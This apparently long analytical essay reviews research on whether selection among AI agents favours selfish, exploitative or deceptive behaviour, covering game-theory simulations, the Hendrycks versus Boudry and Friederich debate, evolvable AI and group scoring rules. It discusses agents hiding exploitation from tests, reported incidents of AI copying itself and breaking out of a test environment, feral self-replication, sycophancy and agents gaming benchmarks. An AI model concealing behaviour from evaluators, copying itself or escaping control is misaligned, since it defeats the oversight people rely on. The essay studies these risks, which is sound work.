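The presence of machines may also change how people treat one another. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) studied this in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In their model, 100 simulated people copy one another's successful strategies. When there are no machines and the simulated people don't know each other's past behaviour, they end up offering almost nothing and accepting such offers.

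The researchers then let machines account for about 10% of each person's partners. The machines were meant to encourage fairness. They were more likely to accept generous offers, and they tried to offer each person the least that person would accept, so people who demanded more got more. Three outcomes were possible, depending mainly on where the population started:

- People become fairer to everyone, as intended.
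- People remain selfish, as if the machines were not there.
- People make offers that machines accept, but demand more than other people offer, so they reject each other's proposals.

The last outcome is worse than ordinary selfishness. When everyone offers nothing and accepts anything, each game still pays out the full sum, and everyone does equally well on average because the roles are random. When people reject each other's offers, the sum is lost in every game between two people, which is about 90% of the games. This outcome can persist because a small change in one person's offers or demands isn't enough to restore any deals with other people. Such a change only affects what that person earns in games with machines, where high demands earn more.

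Well-meaning machines can therefore cause a breakdown that selfish ones might not. In this model, the breakdown disappeared when the machines were stricter, accepting an equal split only half the time and lower offers less often.

Most other research on small minorities of artificial agents has looked for benefits. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a few bots that sometimes acted at random helped people on a network to coordinate, and in which partners that always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more self-interested people. In some mathematical models, a small share of unconditional cooperators is enough to sustain cooperation, although this depends on the selection intensity. A few agents might also reduce cooperation, but that doesn't follow from these results, because people can stop interacting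 with a bot that exploits them and have no reason to avoid one that helps.

The review also notes that such models usually treat AI agents as independent. A company could run thousands of agents that act together. A group that can handle one selfish newcomer at a time might not cope with fifty that arrive at once and support each other in the discussion.

### Four kinds of stability

People who say selfish agents "destabilise" cooperation can mean several things, and a group may be stable in one sense but not another.

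| Kind of stability | What failure looks like | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to invasion | A rare selfish strategy gains imitators and spreads | Selfish AI grew from 2.5% to 54% of the population modelled by Fernandes and colleagues |
| Survival of a shared resource | The stock collapses, or a service stops working | The fishery of Piatti and colleagues survived a greedy newcomer, while all five pastures collapsed soon after one arrived |
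| Continued enforcement of norms | Members stop punishing violations, or the penalties no longer deter anyone | Cooperation faded when Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment |
| Reliable reputation or trust | Past conduct no longer predicts behaviour, so cooperators help exploiters or refuse each other | People rejected each other's offers in one outcome found by Cimpeanu and Stewart |

The newcomer experiment did not test invasion, because no villager could adopt the newcomer's instructions and nobody replaced the less successful agents. A villager might have copied the newcomer's large catches, but that would be learning within the group. Researchers could test invasion by letting each new generation of villagers inherit the instructions of whoever had earned the most.

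The evidence on enforcement comes from simulations with ten agents that followed fixed rules rather than using a language model. After Gupta and colleagues disabled punishment in round 15, the agents cooperated less and the fish ran out sooner. This shows that the norm depended on enforcement. It doesn't show that selfish agents would end enforcement, because the researchers did that themselves. Enforcement would more likely end because members who contribute but never punish gradually replace the punishers. A selfish newcomer could speed this up by leaving punishers worse off, for example by retaliating against them.

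Reputation has the weakest evidence of the four. The people in the ultimatum game had no information about each other's past behaviour, so they had no reputations. Their refusal to deal with one another resembles a loss of trust, but none of these studies measured whether reputations stay accurate when a capable deceiver joins a group that relies on them.

The four don't always occur together. If the GovSim newcomer persuaded the villagers to live on 5 tons a month, the lake would stay full even though the norm of equal shares was gone. Among the adopters of selfish AI, invasion succeeded but total wealth did not fall. Some of the altruistic groups failed with their norm intact, because members obeyed it until one of them starved. The share of selfish agents alone doesn't determine the damage, as was also true in the mixtures of Collective and Selfish programs that Willis and colleagues tested.

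### The argument from capability

The usual argument that a more capable newcomer would be more dangerous starts from reciprocity, which sustains cooperation because an agent that defects loses something later. This works only if the agent depends on its partners and they can identify it as a defector and punish it. A sufficiently capable agent might not need its partners, and might be able to avoid both detection and punishment. It would then have less reason to cooperate than the group's existing members, and the group's norms would not restrain it.

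A capable selfish agent has less reason to reciprocate when it depends less on its partner's help. If help adds b = 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes c = 1 from the helper's, direct reciprocity requires the probability of another round to exceed c/b, or 1/3. If one agent can do most things for itself, so that its partner's help is worth only 1.2 to it, the threshold for that agent rises to 1/1.2, or about 83%. If the help is worth less than 1, no amount of repetition makes the exchange worthwhile for that agent, even if its partner needs its help as much as ever.

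The premise that capable agents depend less on others is plausible for some agents but doesn't follow from capability in general. Even a very capable booking assistant needs the clinic to have appointments, and a skilled negotiator needs someone to negotiate with. In the adoption model, the selfish AIs played far better than the people without AI, but their high payoffs depended entirely on those people being present. Capability reduces dependence when it lets an agent replace what others provide, but often it only lets the agent get more out of them.

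The same threshold applies to identification under indirect reciprocity, where agents must know one another's reputations with a probability above 1/3. Suppose agents normally recognise defectors half the time, but a capable agent lowers this probability to 0.2 by changing its name or cheating only when nobody is watching. It then earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from each cooperator it meets, more than the 2 that cooperators earn from each other. Without better detection, the group could make up for this only if help were worth more than five times what the helper gives up.

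If only one agent can hide this well, the others still recognise ordinary defectors half the time and still do better by cooperating with each other, so the group keeps its norm even though one agent exploits it. But other agents may well be able to copy the method of concealment if it consists of a few lines in a prompt. In this simple model, hidden defection would then spread until no cooperators were left, because hidden defectors earn more than cooperators at every mix of the two.

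An AI agent may have reason to hide that it is artificial even when its aims are harmless. Cimpeanu and Stewart examined a repeated donation game in which an artificial agent looks for a strategy that its human partner will accept as fair. Under most of the conditions they tried, the agent had more difficulty finding one if the person knew it was artificial. In the ultimatum game, disclosure was often the better policy, provided that it helped the agent judge people more accurately. The incentive to conceal therefore depends on the situation and on how people react to machines.

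Finally, the group has to be able to penalize defectors. In the public goods game with three punishers, fines totalling 0.9 left a defector with 1.6, less than the 2 it would get by contributing. If a capable defector avoids half of the fines, it keeps 2.05, more than it would get by contributing. The GovSim villagers had no fines and relied on persuasion, which worked on a newcomer that was willing to be persuaded.

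The three premises support the conclusion that if an agent is selfish and can do without its partners, hide what it does or avoid penalties, it has less reason to cooperate. They don't show that a capable agent will be selfish. The argument also requires the newcomer to be more capable than the members it deals with. In the adoption model, selfish AIs gained nothing from being better at the game when they met only each other, averaging 150, practically the same as people who met only people.

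### Can capable agents also sustain cooperation?

The same abilities that help an agent cheat can help others catch it. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an arms race. Lasting relationships make reciprocity possible, and reciprocity creates an incentive to cheat strategically. Cheating then favours individuals who can detect it, which favours cheats who can evade detection. Nothing guarantees that the detectors stay ahead, but a group whose members use AI to check records and compare accounts might recognise a concealed defector more than a third of the time, whereas people without such help would not.

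Capable agents may also see further ahead. In GovSim, most failures seem to have come more from poor reasoning than from greed. Piatti and colleagues asked each model to work out the largest catch per agent that would not shrink the stock, without telling it that everyone would catch the same amount. How often a model got this right accounted for 82% of the variation in how long its communities survived. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount added four months to the average survival time. A correlation across about fifteen models can't show that this skill was the cause, since better models are better at many things, but the effect of the reminder is some evidence that it was.

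Preventing the agents from talking raised overuse by 22 percentage points. Agents with better language skills might therefore be better at agreeing on limits, but also at persuading others to accept limits that they don't keep themselves.

Foresight encourages restraint only in an agent that expects to be around for the consequences. The newcomer could take 60 tons at once or 10 tons a month, so restraint takes six months to match the immediate catch. If it plans to leave before then for another lake where the villagers will also trust it, it gains more by emptying this one. Foresight would also help it find the more profitable plan of leaving the fish alone and exploiting the villagers. The GovSim results come from agents instructed to maximise their long-run income in one place, where restraint is largely in an agent's own interest.

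### Cancer, worker insects and policing

Biology has a longer record of what happens when parts of a cooperative whole become too independent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues draw on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, in which separate units combine into a larger one, as when cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies with specialised castes. The parts then mostly cooperate because they succeed or fail together.

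More capable parts can do more for the whole, but they are harder to control and may invent ways to benefit themselves at its expense. Cancer cells multiply without regard for the body, some worker insects lay their own eggs rather than help to raise the queen's, and some genes spread within a genome even though they harm the organism that carries them. Parts also tend to become simpler as the whole gains control. Many cells can't survive outside the body, and specialised insect castes have smaller brains. The analogy suggests that making AI agents capable conflicts with keeping them under collective control when they become part of human institutions.

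Bodies and colonies have evolved ways to police selfish behavior by their parts, and they are among the most successful forms of life even though this policing uses a lot of resources. Complex cooperation evolved despite the threat from selfish parts, but it had to include ways to control them.

How reassuring this is depends on how policing arises. Organisms with poor defences against cancer left fewer descendants, so better defences evolved over a very long time. Human institutions can't rely on that process because there are few of them, people have to live through their failures, and AI agents can change in weeks. But an institution's members can notice a new form of cheating and write a rule against it, without waiting for random mutations.

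AI agents are also harder to police than cells, for two reasons. A body's cells are nearly identical genetically, so most of them gain nothing by acting against it, while AI agents in a market may serve owners with opposed interests. An agent that ruins one market can also move to another, whereas a cancer almost always dies with the body it destroys.

Human societies are the most useful exception to the pattern. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, capable, self-interested people have built large-scale cooperation without becoming simple, interchangeable parts. Institutions align people's motives with the needs of the group through stories, reputation, punishment and economic incentives, and individuals move freely between overlapping groups. But those institutions developed among people of roughly similar abilities. Even a clever person who cheats has to sleep, can be in only one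 place at a time and usually faces many others who are just as clever. An agent that runs in thousands of copies and outperforms everyone who might check its work would be much harder to police than anyone human institutions have had to deal with.

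## Do real AI systems undergo this kind of selection?

Researchers told the newcomer in the fishing village to be greedy. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among companies, armies and users will produce selfish agents without such instructions. Boudry and Friederich reply that people are breeding AI to be helpful, much as they bred dogs to be friendly. They disagree mostly about who decides which AI systems get copied, and what those people want.

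### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

The case for the first claim starts with Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems rather than a single one that suddenly overtakes the rest, because individuals, companies and armies will each adapt AI to their own needs. He contrasts this with an optimistic story in which a laboratory called OpenMind works out how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete. Its trustworthy researchers then determine what nearly all AI is like. Hendrycks thinks this is very unlikely, but the story shows how much his argument depends on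 competition among different systems.

Inheritance is the easiest condition to meet, even when progress is rapid. Fast development just means that many generations pass in a short time.

AI systems must also differ in how well they spread. According to Hendrycks, an AI could spread better by being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, or gaining influence or resources. When budgets are tight, a company is more likely to keep an AI it has built into its daily operations than one it can remove in a minute, whether or not the AI has any desire to survive.

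Competition then favours agents with weaker constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and nobody is looking. These extra options can hurt an agent only if other parties react to its having them, but they often do. If a fifth of customers avoid an agent that might cheat them, and it makes 10% more on each remaining deal, it earns 12% less overall. So Hendrycks's point is strongest where customers and partners can't see an agent's constraints.

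He also argues that competition has already been eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models learned from text and acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. At each step, performance improved and developers understood less of what they had built. This is good evidence that competition can reduce transparency, but much weaker evidence that it makes systems selfish, because an opaque system can be harmless.

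Competition had different effects on users in two of Hendrycks's own examples. Web browsers competed for users, and the successful ones gained tabs, pop-up blockers and support for video, which users wanted. Internet Explorer lost even though Microsoft had given it a large built-in advantage. But when TikTok succeeded, its competitors imitated its addictive short clips. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, so we can't tell from those conditions alone whether the winning product will serve its users or exploit them.

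The last part of the argument is that the usual supports of cooperation may not protect people. Reciprocity, for example, requires people to have something to offer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that including humans in decisions would only slow advanced AIs down, so the AIs would have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas. Hendrycks expects AIs to want human opinions at first, because varied groups make better decisions. Once AIs are better at everything, he expects human opinions to improve their decisions no more than toddlers would improve the verdicts of an adult jury.

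That step applies only to AI systems that no longer need people. The earlier steps could apply much sooner, because an instruction that users copy from each other already meets Lewontin's conditions. Exploitation could therefore spread among ordinary agents that still depend on their owners, though the outcome would be less catastrophic than the one Hendrycks fears.

### Domesticated and feral evolution

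Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that meeting them determines which traits will evolve. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the clearest cases of natural selection. Its dimensions include how accurately traits are copied, whether small changes in a trait have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's characteristics rather than luck.

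Many populations are Darwinian in some respects and not in others. An empire can outgrow its rivals without having anything like offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves, and some spread more than others, but they don't mutate. AI is also unusual because computers copy files almost perfectly, so new variants have to come from something other than copying errors. Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks for not saying whether they would come from accidents or from designers, and whether the changes would be small or large.

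The dimension Boudry and Friederich care about most is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can direct variation, because they have some idea what a change will do before they make it. They can also direct selection by choosing which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich think control over selection matters more, because even if every new variant arose at random, the people choosing among them would determine which traits became common.

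Their main analogy is animal breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control are feral. By this standard, an AI system is domesticated as long as people decide which versions to release, copy and retire. It would become feral if it started making copies of itself without supervision.

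Dog owners have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, which favoured meekness and obedience. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through. They say he uses a definition of natural selection that includes breeding to show that AI will evolve, then draws a conclusion that is plausible only for blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between breeding and blind selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it is crucial to what selection produces.

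I think this objection succeeds against the general claim that selection produces selfishness. It does not show that AI will be safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could likewise breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. Those systems would still count as domesticated.

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for survival and resources over many generations without human control. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined millions of robots fighting inside a walled jungle for control of the factory that makes them. The winners reproduce, so the robots become steadily deadlier.

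Even AI systems that escaped human control might not evolve blindly, since intelligent systems could plan their own successors. This is only slightly reassuring, because a planned successor could be as dangerous as an evolved one, depending on the planner's goals.

### Who pays when a product is dangerous?

Competition could still lead people to breed selfish AI by accident. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Passengers want safe flights, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. When the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had expected competition to erode its safety.

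The airline example doesn't transfer well to selfish agents. A passenger who chooses a dangerous airline risks her own life, but the owner of an aggressive booking assistant gets appointments sooner while other people wait longer. Customers have much less reason to avoid products that hurt someone else than products that hurt them.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because an accident can harm neighbours who never bought electricity from the plant. But customers' choices explain little of its safety, and Boudry and Friederich themselves emphasise safety standards, regulation and liability laws. Their examples support the claim that a competitive industry can become safer under good rules, but not that customers' choices alone would protect bystanders.

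Boudry and Friederich also consider that AI has many more uses than these older technologies and could cause harm in many more ways. Nuclear regulators, for example, can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI's many uses will also attract many kinds of tests and rules, none of which obviously favours selfishness.

The other difference is that developers don't understand how their AI systems work internally. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders were in the same position for most of history. They could choose plants and animals with desirable traits, but knew nothing about DNA, and varieties of potato sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. This is a fair reply to the claim that opacity makes selection blind. But the potato example also shows that breeders can have complete control over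 reproduction and still get a harmful trait. Likewise, in the simulated market that charged agents for tokens, the payment rule unintentionally reduced accuracy.

### Do many selectors amount to a breeder?

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to domesticated and feral evolution. According to their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, with its parasites and cheaters.

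They argue that several developments are pushing AI toward this stage, including automated searches for better prompts and agents that reward or deploy themselves, but they don't claim that today's AI has reached it. They also doubt that human-level intelligence is the most important threshold, because simple organisms that evolve can be very hard to control.

One of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objections to Boudry and Friederich is that the breeding analogy assumes too much central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that domestication never needed central control, since thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through separate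 and often unconscious decisions. He adds that people with different preferences will select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

Different preferences among selectors don't prevent this if the selectors share a goal that favors it. Suppose half the owners of booking assistants copy setups that write short messages, and the other half copy setups that write long ones. These preferences cancel out, so the average message length doesn't change. But all of the owners want appointments. If retrying at once gets more of them, both halves will copy the assistants that do so, and the booking service will slow down.

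Every owner in this example is a breeder in Boudry's sense. They choose deliberately, know what they want, and benefit from their own choices. Yet the outcome is the same as in the public goods game. Models of selection by imitation, such as the Fermi rule, don't require anyone to choose blindly. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can have collective results that no participant intended, but they mainly consider whether it would produce power-hungry AI.

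Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "selfish". Boudry and Friederich mostly argue against the idea that AI will evolve a drive to survive and dominate. Their analogy makes that seem unlikely as long as people do the copying. But an agent can exploit others without that drive, because exploitation benefits its owner. Human control over copying offers little protection against this kind of selfishness and may even cause it.

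Dog breeding usually avoids the problem because a dog that bites is also a problem for its owner. But people who benefit from aggressive dogs have bred them. Selection by many selectors therefore counts as domestication if that only means that people control the copying, but it isn't equivalent to selection by a single breeder who cares about the whole population.

### Selection at several stages

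Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that selection doesn't end when a developer releases a model. The developer may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may prefer whatever keeps people engaged or gets past filters, and attackers will prefer whatever works in an attack. This later selection can undo the developer's selection for docility.

Suppose a developer's testing reduces the share of exploitative setups from 10% to 1%, and each exploitative setup then leaves 1.5 times as many copies per round as an ordinary one. Exploitative setups would make up half the population after about 11.3 rounds, compared with 5.4 without the testing, a delay of about six rounds. A larger initial reduction would delay this further, but they would still take over unless exploitation stopped giving them an advantage or new rules kept them from spreading. In practice, the advantage might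 also shrink as exploitation became common, as it does in some games.

Boudry accepts that selection at later stages could cause social harm. He compares this to the harm from cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive because addiction was profitable. In his view, such harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution, and calling the product selfish adds nothing to the explanation.

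That complaint about language is reasonable, but accepting it changes little of what matters to anyone who is harmed. The distinction still helps in deciding what to do. A regulator can hold a company responsible for deliberately making a manipulative product. But if thousands of users each copy a slightly more aggressive prompt, there may be no one who intended the result and no single decision to reverse.

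### What testing leaves behind

Farmers usually select animals and plants for traits that have little effect on how easy they are to control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI is different because people select it for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that let humans control other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where part of the team works, says in a figure caption that selection for cognitive capacity may erode control and weaken alignment.

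Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs are no harder to control now that they far outplay every grandmaster. This is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But chess programs improved only at chess. An agent that can write software, use other computers and persuade people has abilities that would help it avoid control if it had any reason to. Boudry is discussing whether an AI system would want to escape, while Müller and his co-authors are discussing what would happen to control if it did.

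An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also deceive them by hiding its selfishness to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is nearly circular, because the system would already have to be selfish. They add that a truly Darwinian version of this scenario would require AI systems to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

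However, selection can favour concealment without any agent planning to conceal anything. Imagine 1,000 candidate agents, of which 900 are harmless, 80 exploit people openly, and 20 happen to do so only in situations that the tests don't cover. Suppose the tests remove 95% of the open exploiters and 10% of the others:

| | Before testing | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
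| Harmless agents | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Open exploiters | 80 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Exploiters in untested situations | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Exploiters as a share of all agents | 10% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Share of exploiters that tests mostly miss | 20% | 82% | 99% |

Both sides are right about this example. Testing removes most of the exploiters, as Boudry would expect from domestication. It also changes which exploiters remain, so a later test of the same kind is much less effective. The initial selfishness needs an explanation, but it could come from ordinary variation among agents or from users' instructions.

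Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that if self-copying AI had already escaped control, an imperfect attempt to eliminate it would favour the copies that were best at avoiding elimination, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees, and thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

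Boudry doesn't expect this to end in catastrophe. Attackers and defenders have competed over computer viruses for decades without a permanent winner or a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But he and Friederich had classed most computer viruses as copying without mutation. Although some viruses alter their own code, most improvements come from human programmers, so the history of viruses is weak evidence of how fast defenders could respond to AI systems that evolve. Boudry's better argument is that defenders would have capable AI of their own.

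### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry turned his essay into a short letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought his opponents had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues argued in their July 2026 reply that when some experts think a technology could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

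In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose when they delay or ban a technology. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuels, and opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that could have prevented blindness. He takes more seriously a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has allowed for such a principle. The two sides would then need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and neither offers a way to estimate that.

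They disagree more concretely about testing. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits how well anyone can test for rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent fails badly once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If users then give it a million tasks, they can expect about ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure before release, the developer would need to run about 300,000 tests that resemble real use.

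Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits. That is true, but the damage from a breeder's mistake usually spreads slowly. A dog with an unexpected temper can bite a few people before its owner notices, while a developer can give millions of people the same flawed agent on the same day.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry uses the biological definition, under which an organism deceives others when its false signals help it survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing patterns meets this definition even though it understands nothing. He argues that a language model doesn't meet it, because once the model is in use, its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that AI development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than whole systems that face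 pressure to survive.

This seems right for a single conversation with a fixed model. It is less convincing for instructions that people copy because they work. If a prompt that leads an agent to make false claims wins more contracts, and other bidders adopt it for that reason, its spread depends on successful deception. The prompt then meets Boudry's standard, even though the model never changes.

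Müller and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that the danger may be near. In some, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. In others, they broke into computers and copied themselves there. A reader who commented on *What Does AI Want?* pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These cases count against Boudry's claim that AI systems just sit and wait for input, at least once someone has given them a task. They don't show that feral evolution has begun, which would require the copies to persist without supervision and meet Lewontin's conditions themselves.

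The boundary between breeding and an ecosystem is still unclear. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction is useful but will be hard to apply until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* questions another part of the case, the comparison with major evolutionary transitions such as the origin of multicellular life. AI systems are growing more complex and working in teams, but similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so these trends aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

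### Where current practice falls

Different parts of AI development fall in different places between breeding and an ecosystem:

| Practice | Who makes the copies | What decides which versions spread | Closest scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer chooses which model to release | The developer | The developer's tests and commercial aims | Breeder |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An automated process | Coding benchmarks chosen by people | Breeder |
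| Customers choose among models | Developers, in response to demand | Each customer's own results and preferences | Many separate breeders |
| Users copy each other's prompts | The users | Each user's own results | Many separate breeders |
| An agent copies itself without supervision | The agent | Whatever allows copies to persist | Ecosystem |

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Successful agents can then become the parents of others. The agents also get better at modifying code, including the code that produces new agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard it as one of the techniques gradually moving towards an ecosystem.

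Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, agents fix software bugs, and Polyglot is a set of coding challenges. An agent's scores largely determine whether it reproduces, and none of the agents copies itself outside the experiment. I think he is right that this is breeding, even though no person has to approve each copy.

It also isn't much of a test of whether selection favours exploitation. The agents have no shared resource to deplete and no partners to cheat, so an agent can't raise its score at another's expense. The more plausible danger is that an agent finds a way to pass the tests without properly fixing the bugs. It would then have as many descendants as an agent that fixed them and got the same score, so people who choose a benchmark may still not control everything it rewards.

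The evidence from market choice is more mixed. Boudry cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. We should expect this if customers prefer models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them. But the tests mostly measure whether a model behaves well towards its user and developer. In the simulations with 512 users, people who switched to more successful setups often ended up with selfish ones, even though those setups followed their instructions.

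The AI systems customers select may not be good for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that nothing in the development of AI would give it a desire to dominate people. It argues that selection for usefulness has instead made AI submissive and sycophantic, so it tends to confirm what users already believe. Some users have become paranoid or psychotic, or have killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged their delusions or despair.

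Hendrycks also predicted that selecting AI systems that appear useful would make them sycophantic. Boudry expects the same trait but sees an AI that is eager to please as plainly domesticated, while Hendrycks thinks sycophancy shows that a trait can spread because people like it and still harm them. These views are compatible, and together they suggest that domestication protects people only as well as their choices reflect their interests.

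At present, selection for individual success is probably most likely to matter for prompts. They are easy to write, anyone can copy or edit one, and nobody oversees the whole population. Leading models, by contrast, are few and expensive to train, and each developer can retrain its own if it behaves badly. Developers still have some control over how far selection on prompts could go, because a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model is capable of and does not refuse. The argument that exploitative prompts would spread this way rests so far on simulations rather than records of what real users copy.

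### Would loyalty among agents protect people?

Hendrycks's claim about selfishness concerns how AIs would treat people, so it could hold even if AI agents often gave up their own success to help other agents, and so weren't selfish in the usual individual sense. He argues that selfish species tend to do better than species that are altruistic towards *other* species, which leaves plenty of room for altruism within a species. He also expects AIs to cooperate with each other on a scale that people can't match, since one AI could maintain thousands or millions of relationships at once.

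Kin selection theory shows why agents' loyalty to one another need not help outsiders. For example, one of two purchasing agents that run on the same setup might give up a contract worth 1 so that the other can win a contract worth 3, causing the customer to overpay by 5. Hamilton's rule compares only the 1 and the 3, so selection favours the sacrifice if relatedness is above 1/3, even though the agents and the customer together are worse off by 3. The customer's loss affects the outcome only if it changes how many copies the agents leave, for instance because the customer notices and stops using them.

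Without the second agent, the first would have had no reason to give up the contract. Loyalty makes the customer worse off here because it lets the agents do something together that neither would gain from doing alone. Strategies that recognise their own kind have a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Loyalty could protect people if agents extended it to them, or if the agents' success depended on how well people did. Self-sacrifice doesn't make either of these likely. Boudry and Friederich mention social insects that die attacking intruders to protect their hive. The insects' self-sacrifice makes them more dangerous to outsiders.

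## What can stop selection from favouring selfish agents?

Exploitation spreads among users' agents only if it benefits the users and they are free to copy it. A designer or regulator can therefore change what counts as success, which agents deal with each other, what others can observe and enforce, or who may make copies.

### Scoring agents by their group

The most direct change is to select agents by their group's success instead of their own. In the public goods game with k = 2 and groups of four, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 but raises its group's average payoff by 0.25. If a designer copies agents according to their group's average, contributors have an advantage of 0.25 even when groups are formed at random.

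A group's average score does not show how its members divide their earnings. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) tests a rule that gives every member the score of whoever did worst. If each member of one group of four collects 10 units and the members of another collect 25, 9, 9 and 9, the second group has the higher average (13 against 10), but the first wins under the weakest-member rule (10 against 9).

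In the main task, four simulated agents started in the corners of a room of 16 by 16 squares filled with food. For 100 time steps they could move, collect food, beep to one another and hand food over. The small networks that controlled them evolved in a population of 100 over 50,000 generations. The researchers scored each group by its weakest member, its average or its best member. They formed groups either from different members of the population or from four clones of one agent, and ran each version 40 times.

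Groups of clones collected the most food when they were scored on either their average harvest or their weakest member's harvest, with no significant difference between the two. However, groups scored on their weakest member divided the food almost equally, while in groups scored on their best member, one agent typically got a disproportionate share. Scoring on the weakest member also gave the most equal results when agents learned by reinforcement in a smaller room, and in a second task where agents crossed an intersection and earned more for reaching their goals quickly.

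According to the paper's abstract, fair-minded agents did better than purely selfish ones, but the main experiments don't test this. All three rules gave every member of a group the same score, so no agent's success depended only on its own harvest. The results show that, compared with scoring by the average, the weakest-member rule can make a group more equal without reducing its total harvest.

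The weakest-member rule penalises the first agent to contribute in a public goods game. Foraging also can't reveal this weakness, because no agent has to give anything up for the others. In the public goods game, contributors are the poorest members of any mixed group, so a lone contributor among three defectors lowers the group's lowest payoff from 1 to 0.5. In random groups of four, contributors would spread under this rule only if they started with more than about 21% of the population, whereas scoring by the average has no such threshold.

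### Can a group reward survive users' choices?

A designer's group reward affects selection only while the designer decides which agents to copy. Once users choose for themselves, private benefit counts too. Suppose an agent's fitness is a weighted average of its group's average payoff and its own payoff. Contributors then spread only if the weight on the group's payoff is above

(n − k)/(n − 1)

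With k = 2, this is two-thirds in groups of four and about 98% in groups of 64. So in a large group, even a little selection by private benefit favours defectors.

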